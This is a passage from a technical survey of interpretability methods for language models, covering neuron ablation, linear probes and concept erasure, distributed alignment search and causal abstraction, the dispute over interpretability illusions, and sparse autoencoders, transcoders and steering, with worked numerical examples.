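The essay drew both praise and criticism. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

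Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a neuron to have a single job. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes several criteria in current use, including whether a neuron responds to a coherent set of inputs, whether a short description fits it, and whether it plays one causal role. A neuron can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, node C in the toy network always equals x, so a short description fits it perfectly, but it has no effect on the output. A count of neurons with clear descriptions can therefore include neurons that aren't mediators.

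Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tested causal importance more directly. On each token they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero, and the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on its strong activations, but this test gives little information about any one neuron. In a second test, they ablated an individual neuron and then replaced its strong activations with values that another model had predicted from a written description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair, so the descriptions capture much of what the rest of the network uses.

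The 92.2% figure overstates the reduction in active neurons. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLP blocks, called experts, and also to a shared expert that is always on. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that when the shared expert's neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because each expert receives a narrow range of tokens.

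Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. They read the added vector with the Jacobian lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into concepts. The lens uses an average of the network's derivatives over many positions, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that some of these derivatives are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.

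One of their examples shows the limits of the 1% figure. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. By their measure, it contributes one concept. But ablating it to remove a fact about the program could also weaken the model's knowledge of the Gospel, so the neuron is not selective for either fact.

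Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact. A researcher who patched these neurons one at a time might see almost no effect and wrongly dismiss them all.

The strongest causal evidence about neurons comes from testing them in sets. Arora and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with four sentence structures, measuring agreement as the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verbs. They selected hidden neurons on 300 pairs of prompts per structure and tested them on 40 new pairs. The model kept almost the whole logit difference when they left about 200 neurons intact and set all the other hidden neurons to their average values. It lost almost all of the difference when they set only those 200 to their averages. The neurons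 were close to both sufficient and necessary for agreement in these sentences. All the sentences came from fixed templates, so the same 200 might not be enough for agreement in ordinary text.

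## Directions and subspaces found from a stated hypothesis

Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to account for one grammatical choice. A researcher who can name the concept in advance can instead look for one or a few directions that carry it across many neurons.

### Reading a concept and changing it

A researcher with labelled examples can estimate a direction in two simple ways. One is to train a linear probe, which multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight and adds the results, and use the weights as the direction. The other is to average the activations for each class and subtract one average from the other.

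The direction a probe finds can differ from the difference between the class averages. Suppose that in a layer of two neurons, a concept c, which is 0 or 1, adds 2c to neuron 1, while the topic of the text adds some amount t to both neurons. The activation is then (2c + t, t). If topics are equally common in both classes, the class averages differ by (2, 0), which is the change the concept makes to the layer. The best probe has direction (1, −1), which is better for reading the concept because subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 cancels t and leaves 2c.

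This matters once we add the causal step. To patch an activation h along a direction v of length 1, we replace only its coordinate on v:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Suppose c is 1 in the source run and 0 in the run we patch, with the same topic in both. Patching along the class-average direction raises neuron 1 by 2, as the concept would. Patching along the probe's direction raises neuron 1 by only 1 and lowers neuron 2 by 1, although the concept doesn't affect neuron 2. If the topics also differ, the class-average patch copies that difference at neuron 1 too.

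### Erasing a concept

A researcher can also remove a concept, rather than replace its value, and see whether the behaviour survives. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this test in 2021 as amnesic probing. They trained a probe, removed the part of every activation that lay along its direction, and repeated this with new probes until none could detect the concept. They then measured how much the predictions of the language model BERT changed. A probe's accuracy in detecting a concept was a poor predictor of how much BERT relied on it.

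Repeated removal can erase too much. In the two-neuron layer, removing (1, −1) leaves the sum of the neurons, 2c + 2t, which still gives some information about c. The next round removes the sum too, leaving nothing of the topic. If the model's predictions get worse, the lost topic may be the reason.

LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, erases a concept in one step. It relies on a theorem that no linear probe can predict a concept better than a constant guess if every class has the same average activation. LEACE therefore makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a concept with two values, this amounts to reading the concept with the best linear probe and subtracting the result along the difference between the class averages. In our example, if both values of c are equally common, every activation becomes (t + 1, t), which removes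 the concept and keeps the topic. Non-linear traces of a concept can survive LEACE in a real network, so the network may still use the concept even if erasure leaves its behaviour unchanged.

### Authority that a model represents but may not use

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (September 2026) applied both a readout and a patch to the same concept. They gave models false claims with different degrees of authority, such as "The grass is definitely purple" and "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple." The models followed the claim more often when it sounded authoritative. To find a direction for authority, the researchers subtracted class averages on prompts where the claim was true, then tested the direction on prompts where the claim conflicted with the model's stored knowledge.

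Adding four times the average difference to the activations on low-authority prompts made Qwen2.5-7B follow the context on 76% of them, up from 14%. This shows that the direction can control the choice, but such a large push is weak evidence that the model normally uses it. Shih and colleagues therefore took matched pairs of high- and low-authority prompts and swapped their naturally occurring coordinates along the direction, at each of eight layers in turn. On average, a swap produced about 34% of the total effect of authority in Qwen, 28% in Llama 3.1 8B and 15% in OLMo 2 7B, while swaps along random directions did almost nothing. The paper reports figures twice as large because it adds the effect of putting the high-authority value into the low-authority prompt to the effect of the reverse, instead of averaging the two.

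Another of their experiments shows how a probe can give a false positive. They estimated an authority direction from facts about states and tested it on facts about countries, and vice versa. The direction separated high from low authority almost perfectly, yet swapping along it had an effect of at most 0.038 at any of the 28 layers. A probe is trained to predict the label, whether or not later parts of the model use the same information. The model might still use authority in a form spread over several layers, since these swaps changed one layer at a time and single-layer swaps also had smaller effects on the colour questions.

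### Distributed alignment search

Class averages require a concept label for each example, and they don't take into account how the network uses the concept. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The method starts from a hypothesis about the network's computation and learns a subspace that behaves as the hypothesis predicts.

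Take a network that adds two-digit numbers. We might guess that it uses a carry-the-one variable, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to at least 10 and 0 otherwise. The hypothesised causal graph then has three calculations:

- The carry depends on the two ones digits.
- The ones digit of the answer depends on the same two digits.
- The tens part of the answer is the sum of the tens digits plus the carry.

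Suppose we patch the run on a base prompt, "17 + 4 =", using a source prompt, "12 + 5 =". The base has a carry of 1 and the answer 21. The source has a carry of 0 and the answer 17. If we set the carry in the base to 0, the ones digit stays at 1 and the tens digit falls from 2 to 1, so the answer should become 11. Neither prompt normally gives 11, so a patch that copies the source's answer would fail the test.

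Now suppose that two neurons, h₁ and h₂, store the carry and the ones digit in a mixed form. We can separate them by rotating the activation into new coordinates:

$$z_1 = 0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2, \qquad z_2 = -0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2$$

Here z₁ is five times the carry and z₂ is the ones digit of the answer. Other neurons hold the sum of the tens digits, which is 1 for both prompts. Later layers round each reading to the nearest value it can take.

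| Run | Neurons (h₁, h₂) | Rotated coordinates (z₁, z₂) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 17 + 4 | (2.2, 4.6) | (5, 1) | 21 |
| Source, 12 + 5 | (−5.6, 4.2) | (0, 7) | 17 |
| Base with z₁ from the source | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | 11 |
| Base with neuron 1 from the source | (−5.6, 4.6) | (0.32, 7.24) | 17 |
| Base with neuron 2 from the source | (2.2, 4.2) | (4.68, 0.76) | 21 |

Only the swap of z₁ gives 11. Patching neuron 1 copies the ones digit along with the carry, and patching neuron 2 changes too little to affect the answer. In a real network nobody knows the rotation beforehand, so the method learns it:

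1. Choose a variable in the hypothesised graph, a place in the network, and a number of coordinates, k.
2. Collect many pairs of base and source prompts. For each pair, use the graph to work out the answer y\* that the base should give with the source's value of the variable.
3. Run the network on both prompts and multiply each activation by an orthogonal matrix R, which preserves lengths and right angles.
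4. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source.
5. Multiply by the inverse of R to return to the original neurons, and let the network finish its computation.
6. Adjust R by gradient descent to make y\* more likely, keeping the network's own weights fixed.
7. Test the finished rotation on new pairs.

The training loss is the cross-entropy between the patched network's prediction and the expected answer, summed over the pairs:

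$$\text{loss}(R) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log p_R(y^* \mid \text{base}, \text{source})$$

Here p_R is the probability the network gives to y\* after the swap. The remaining coordinates keep their values from the base and can hold other variables in the hypothesis or, as Grant and colleagues describe, activity irrelevant to the behaviour.

The number of coordinates must also be searched for. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains a separate rotation for each of several numbers and keeps the best, while *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number together with the rotation. A rotation can isolate two concepts only if their directions are at right angles. In the earlier layer with activation (2c + t, t), the concept acts along (1, 0) and the topic along (1, 1), so no single rotated coordinate could transfer all of the concept and none of the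 topic.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers in this tradition call activation patching an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the hypothesised graph predicts:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network answers } y^*}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

If 180 of 200 carry swaps give the expected sum, the accuracy is 90%. The choice of pairs affects how to interpret this accuracy. When base and source have the same carry, the expected answer is the base's original answer, so a patch that does nothing passes. If half the pairs were like this, that patch would score 50%.

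Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a small network that receives four objects and decides whether the first pair and the second pair have the same relation, both equal or both unequal. They hypothesized that the network works out whether each pair is equal before comparing the two results. In the first layer, the learned rotation reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs. A search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%, where guessing gives 50%. They then tried to split the subspace for the first pair's equality to find the identity of that pair's first object, and accuracy stayed near 50%. This suggests that the network stores the relation itself and not the objects from which a later layer could compute it.

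Geiger and colleagues got a different result with BERT, a language model they trained to judge whether one sentence implies another when a single word changes, as when "taxi" becomes "car". A subspace for the relation between the two words again reached 100% accuracy. But by learning a second rotation inside this subspace, they could recover one word's identity with 97% to 98% accuracy. The subspace apparently stored the two words, and the model could compute the relation from them later. So even perfect accuracy doesn't show whether the network has computed the named variable or only stored the information needed to compute it.

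Even a sensible hypothesis can score poorly. In the work described earlier, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues found little or no sign of the carry variable in two language models.

### Causal abstraction and the three-variable chain

Distributed alignment search is one application of causal abstraction, a theory of faithful simplification. Applying the theory requires a translation from states of the network to states of the hypothesised graph. The graph is an exact abstraction if intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same state as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the graph.

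In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, a network adds three numbers. Suppose it adds the first two and then adds the third. If we take the intermediate sum from the run on (4, 5, 6), which is 9, and insert it into the run on (1, 3, 5), the output should be 9 + 5 = 14. If the network instead added the last two numbers first, the inserted sum would be 11 and the output would be 1 + 11 = 12. Both orders of addition always give the correct total on ordinary inputs, so only the intervention distinguishes them.

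Geiger and colleagues treat causal mediation analysis as a special case in which the graph is a three-variable chain from input to mediator to output. Because the chain has no arrow from the input straight to the output, it is exact only if the indirect effect equals the total effect. In the toy network with Y = 2M + B, if the chain through M were exact, inserting M = 3 into the run on x = 0 would change the output from 0 to 7. The actual output is 6 because B keeps its old value. The chain through M alone is therefore only approximate, but treating M and B together as one mediator makes it exact.

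Concept erasure has been placed under a collider, a graph in which two variables both have arrows to a third. Larger graphs can describe whole algorithms and predict the answer that each swap of activations should give. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. Like other counts of changed answers, it can miss a mediator that carries only part of the effect. An indirect effect measures how much of the behaviour passes through a part of the network, and it needs no predicted answer for each swap.

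### The dispute over dormant paths

The normally inactive pathways that Makelov and colleagues linked to ROME's edits can also mislead a search for subspaces. Their demonstration uses a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units are (x, 0, x), and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first unit changes with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is called disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is called dormant. The third carries x to the output.

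Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected unit and adds part of it to the dormant one. It therefore appears to transfer x, even though the third unit, which normally carries x, has not changed.

This can easily happen in MLP blocks. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the hidden neurons cannot affect the block's output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search on the task with John and Mary to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first. They searched the MLP block in layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and the residual stream just after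 it.

| What they patched at the last token | Share of the logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All hidden neurons in the MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that name mover heads do not read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
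| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A value above 100% means that the model, on average, scores the wrong name higher than the correct one. The direction in the MLP block had a sizeable effect, but removing the disconnected part eliminated most of it, and patching the entire block slightly strengthened the correct answer. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect, and it was similar to the direction that most strongly shifts the name mover heads' attention between the two names.

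Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a genuine representation can also have a disconnected part, because natural activations vary in directions that later layers ignore. As an example, they apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, the only unit that really carries x. Patching this unit from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 5, but they get only 1.8 after removing the disconnected part of its direction, so the test would reject it.

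Wu and colleagues get 1.8 because they remove the disconnected part of the vector and patch with what remains, which is shorter than 1. If we first restore it to length 1, as the usual patching formula requires, the output is 5. The same happens with the direction through the dormant unit, so the properly scaled test flags neither direction in this tiny network. The example does not show that the test rejects genuine directions, although the general point about natural variation still holds.

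Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. They regard a direction that changes 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right, as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a task and that three with such an effect would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment on facts that trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, because such a direction could merely force one answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones, which Makelov and colleagues had done for the task with names.

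The two groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for name position, they got about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP block. The groups disagree about what to call a subspace whose effect disappears when the whole block is changed. The block might contain two real signals that normally cancel, in which case patching one would reveal it. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because they found similar directions even after replacing the block's weights with random ones. That is strong evidence that the patch's effect doesn't reflect something the block has learned. What matters for mediation analysis is that name order has almost no indirect effect through the block as a whole. Searching the residual stream is safer because no earlier component can bypass the patch at that token.

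### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, which is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows non-linear maps too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

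- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

A complicated enough map can produce this result by acting as a lookup table. Each input has its own activation, so the activations determine both the base and the source, and the map can assign each pair an activation that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, ignoring rounding. They concede that the third can fail in theory, since some networks cannot produce every output.

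Their experiments go further than the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. On Pythia language models with random weights, non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in the task with two names, for an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. In the equality task, accuracy with linear maps fell in the later layers, which seemed to show where the network held the two equality relations, but accuracy with non-linear maps was nearly perfect in every layer.

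The proof does not cover linear maps. In the largest Pythia model tested, the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training, while a sufficiently complex non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. This makes the linear results more believable, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. But linear maps sometimes did better than the model, and Geiger and colleagues had already found that a rotation could raise accuracy on a random network if its hidden layer was very large. Restricting the search to linear maps assumes something about how networks store concepts, and a good score alone cannot confirm that assumption.

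Testing on new material helps show whether a map has memorised its training examples. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map's accuracy was low, as one would expect if it had memorised the names. Researchers still have no agreed way to decide how complex a map should be allowed to be, a problem they had already met with probes. Even a restricted map may not settle which algorithm a network uses, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds that several algorithms can align with the same network.

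### Extra coordinates and shuffled labels

A subspace can work on new examples without being specific to the concept. Shih and colleagues found this when they expanded their authority direction in Qwen2.5-7B into a subspace. They estimated the directions from questions about 36 subjects, such as grass, and tested them on 24 others. The first direction was the difference between class averages. The others captured the main remaining differences between high- and low-authority prompts when the claim conflicted with the model's knowledge.

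| Coordinates swapped at each layer | Share of the total effect on unseen subjects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 69.1% |
| 3 | 75.5% |
| 4 | 83.6% |

Adding a second coordinate more than doubled the effect, and four coordinates reproduced most of it. To check whether the gain depended on authority, the researchers shuffled the high- and low-authority labels on the training activations 99 times, keeping the classes balanced within each colour, and fitted new directions each time. The directions from shuffled labels matched or beat the real ones all 99 times with two coordinates and 66 times with four. The two-coordinate result also failed a control that kept the original authority direction and mixed the additional ones at random.

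The extra coordinates affect the model's choice on unseen subjects, but finding them did not require the correct labels. One likely reason is that swapping more coordinates copies more of everything that differs between two prompts, and swapping all of them would replace the whole activation. Testing on unseen subjects would detect a map that had memorised its examples, but not a subspace that also carries other differences between the prompts. There is better evidence that the original single direction carries authority. In Qwen, its effect was about seven times that of the strongest control direction drawn from the activations' natural variation.

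## Features found without a hypothesis, and concepts that are not linear

Shih and colleagues could search for the concept of authority because they had already thought of it. If a network organises information differently from how the researcher does, a search for the researcher's concept can fail even though the network represents a very similar concept.

### Black and white, mine and theirs

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then tried to read the contents of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. Linear probes did poorly and non-linear ones did well, so the network seemed to store the board in a non-linear form. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg relabelled the pieces as "mine" or "theirs" from the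 point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes then worked almost perfectly. When they used the directions found by these probes to flip a piece in the activations, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board.

Arithmetic shows why the first labels, black and white, failed. Let m be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A piece is black when mt = 1. Suppose the network stores m along one direction and each side is to move equally often. Then black pieces have m = 1 half the time and m = −1 the other half, and so do white pieces. The two colours therefore have the same average activation, so by the theorem behind LEACE, no linear probe can predict colour better than a constant guess.

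Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg still needed to guess the right labels. Unsupervised methods are meant to avoid this guesswork by deriving candidate concepts from the activations alone.

### How a sparse autoencoder proposes features

A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i$$

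Here wᵢ is the vector that detects feature i, vᵢ is the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction x̂, and fᵢ is its strength. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and b and cᵢ are learned constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the following loss over activations from a large sample of text:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises total feature strength, which pushes most features to zero on any given input. λ sets the balance between the two. Each vᵢ is fixed at length 1 because otherwise halving every strength and doubling the length of every vᵢ would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Some newer versions penalise the number of active features instead.

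This loss does not include the original network's output. An autoencoder trained on the toy network's nodes M, B and C would have to reconstruct C, even though C affects nothing. Mueller and colleagues therefore class sparse autoencoders as correlational. A feature counts as a mediator only if patching it changes the output. The list of features is also incomplete and depends partly on chance, because two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features.

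### Keeping the reconstruction error

The reconstruction is never perfect, so replacing x with x̂ changes the network's behaviour before anyone patches a feature. The solution is to calculate the error, ε = x − x̂, and add it back:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + \varepsilon$$

The right-hand side equals the original activation exactly, but now each feature strength and the error are separate nodes that a researcher can patch.

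Suppose a two-neuron layer has features along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), b is zero, and the output is Y = h₁ + 10h₂. On the clean prompt the activation is (3.5, 1.5) and the autoencoder gives both features a strength of 2. The reconstruction is (3.2, 1.6) and the error is (0.3, −0.1). On the counterfactual prompt, feature 1 has a strength of 0.

| State of the layer | Activation | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | (3.5, 1.5) | 18.5 |
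| Reconstruction without the error | (3.2, 1.6) | 19.2 |
| Feature 1 patched, error kept | (1.5, 1.5) | 16.5 |
| Feature 1 patched, error dropped | (1.2, 1.6) | 17.2 |

With the error kept, the indirect effect of feature 1 is 18.5 − 16.5 = 2. If the error is dropped, the effect appears to be 1.3, because dropping it raises the output by 0.7. Researchers can also patch the error itself. If that has a large effect, the features don't capture part of what distinguishes the prompts.

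### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this decomposition to study subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer, each with 64 times as many features as the activation had neurons. They estimated the indirect effect of every feature and error node from gradients and kept the nodes with the largest effects. To measure faithfulness, they set everything outside the circuit to its average value on the task and scaled the result so the full model scored 1 and a model with every node averaged scored 0.

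On new sentences, fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the model's ability to do the task, while it took ablating hundreds of neurons to do the same.

The comparison is less one-sided than it appears from these numbers. An error node is a whole vector but counts as one node, and the neuron circuits had no equivalent. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes in the residual stream, performance fell sharply. They also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because early components tend to handle specific words that may not recur in new sentences. Arora and colleagues later showed that using output neurons rather than hidden ones had put neurons at a disadvantage.

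Small circuits are useful because people can interpret them. Marks and colleagues interpreted by hand a circuit of 86 nodes for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others detect the start of the clause that interrupts the sentence. Attention features carry the subject's number to the end of that clause, where later features promote the matching verb. Over 85% of the features also appeared in the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", so the model seems to treat the two structures alike. But the 86 nodes had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so this account leaves out most of what the model does to choose the verb.

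### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether interpretable features help to correct a model. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses', using only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted the label perfectly, so the classifier could fit the training labels using either gender or profession.

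In "Sparse Feature Circuits", Marks et al. studied a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses. They found 67 features with large effects on its predictions and read examples of the text that activated each one. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including one that responded to words associated with women, and set those 55 to zero. The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

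| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy for profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed with the help of balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

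A classifier that ignores gender should agree with it about 50% of the time. Removing features brought agreement close to that level without any labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Marks and colleagues could not run the same procedure with neurons because they could interpret essentially none of them. They instead chose neurons by their effect on gender predictions in the balanced data, but this still worked much less well than removing features.

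This is good evidence that the 55 features jointly carried the gender cue to the classifier's decision. It is weaker evidence that people could find a cue they did not expect, because the experimenters had put this one there and gender is easy to recognise in a list of words. The method also depends on the autoencoder having learned features for the unwanted cue.

### Steering and the choice of feature

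Features have done less well at steering, which means changing a model's activations as it writes so that its text expresses a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. Another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. A separate test scored how well each method detects the concept in text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

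| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

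Two kinds of supervised direction did better than the autoencoder features, but the linear probe did worse. Choosing features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor result is partly due to taking their concepts from automatically written descriptions, many of which describe single words and miss more abstract patterns.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that researchers had been choosing the wrong features for steering. Some features mainly detect patterns in the input, others mainly promote particular words in the output, and few do both. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if "primary" had come just before. Amplifying a feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" produced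 a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

Arad and colleagues find features of the second kind by first listing the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most when multiplied by the model's output matrix. They then amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how likely the best-ranked of these tokens becomes. When they kept only features that scored at least 0.1 on this measure, the steering scores in two layers of the larger Gemma model were 0.546 and 0.470, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench.

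Filtering explains only part of this improvement. Arad and colleagues already scored 0.293 and 0.387 when they reran the test without a filter. In the later layer, most of the gain came from differences between the two runs, such as the instructions sampled or the ratings. The filter also appears to drop a concept from the test whenever it rejects that concept's feature. If so, the filtered averages cover only concepts whose feature passed, while the averages for the competing methods cover every concept.

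Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches per site. Steering then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but still worse than prompting. Dropping Arad and colleagues' filter made little difference, so better labels probably account for much of the improvement. This result, too, is about the best-matched features, not typical ones.

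A steering score is only indirect evidence for mediation analysis. Steering often pushes a feature far beyond its natural range, and the score measures whether good text follows. An indirect effect measures how much the output depends on the value the feature actually takes. A feature that detects "primary" can mediate the prediction of "school" well and still be useless for steering a story towards schools.

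### Transcoders and groups of features

An autoencoder feature describes the state of the network at one point, but not how the next block uses it. Transcoders, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda applied to language models in 2024, describe a step of the computation. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - T(x) \rVert + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

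Each feature now reads the block's input along wᵢ and writes to its output along vᵢ. If feature i writes to the residual stream and feature j reads from it in a later layer, the direct connection between them has the same strength, vᵢ · wⱼ, for every input, apart from the rescaling that the network applies before each block. A connection between autoencoder features varies with the input because it runs through the real MLP block, whose response to one feature depends on everything else in the activation.

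A drawback of a transcoder is that it replaces part of the network's computation. It could predict the block's output accurately but calculate it differently, so a connection found in the transcoder is still a hypothesis about the original model. Patching the feature's direction in the original network tests whether that direction has the predicted effect.

A single feature can also be too small a unit. Larger autoencoders often split a concept into several features, for example one for plural people and another for plural objects. Patching either one would show an effect on only some prompts. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal for steering, and that features pointing in a similar direction to a probe for the concept tend to steer about equally well. Researchers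 can treat such a group G as one mediator by patching all its features at once:

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x + \sum_{i \in G} \big(f_i(x_{\text{source}}) - f_i(x)\big)\, v_i$$

A larger group is more likely to cover the whole concept, but it also copies more of everything else, as the extra coordinates did in the authority experiment.

### Days of the week on a circle

Some features belong together because they represent a concept with more than one dimension. In 2024, Engels and colleagues clustered autoencoder features and found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. They tested models on questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" and could change the answer by changing the position on the circle.

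Suppose day k, counting Monday as 0, lies at the point (cos(360°k/7), sin(360°k/7)). Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). Patching both coordinates from Friday into Tuesday gives Friday. Patching only the first gives (−0.90, 0.78), which is outside the circle and closest to Thursday, a day that neither prompt mentioned. Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so patching only that coordinate between them would have no effect, and a researcher might conclude that the layer does not carry the day.

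The valid patch therefore replaces the whole plane. The plane is still a linear subspace, so distributed alignment search with two coordinates could find it. But no fixed direction represents "later in the week". The step from Monday to Wednesday is (−1.22, 0.97). Adding this to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−2.12, 1.41), which is far outside the circle and still closest to Thursday. Moving forward two days requires rotating by two sevenths of a turn, which takes Thursday to Saturday.

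### Values stored as magnitudes

If a network stores a value in the length of a vector, the valid patch rescales the vector without turning it:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{source}} \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}\, h$$

If h is (3, 4), with length 5, and the source has length 10, the result is (6, 8). Copying the source's coordinates would also copy its direction, which may carry other information.

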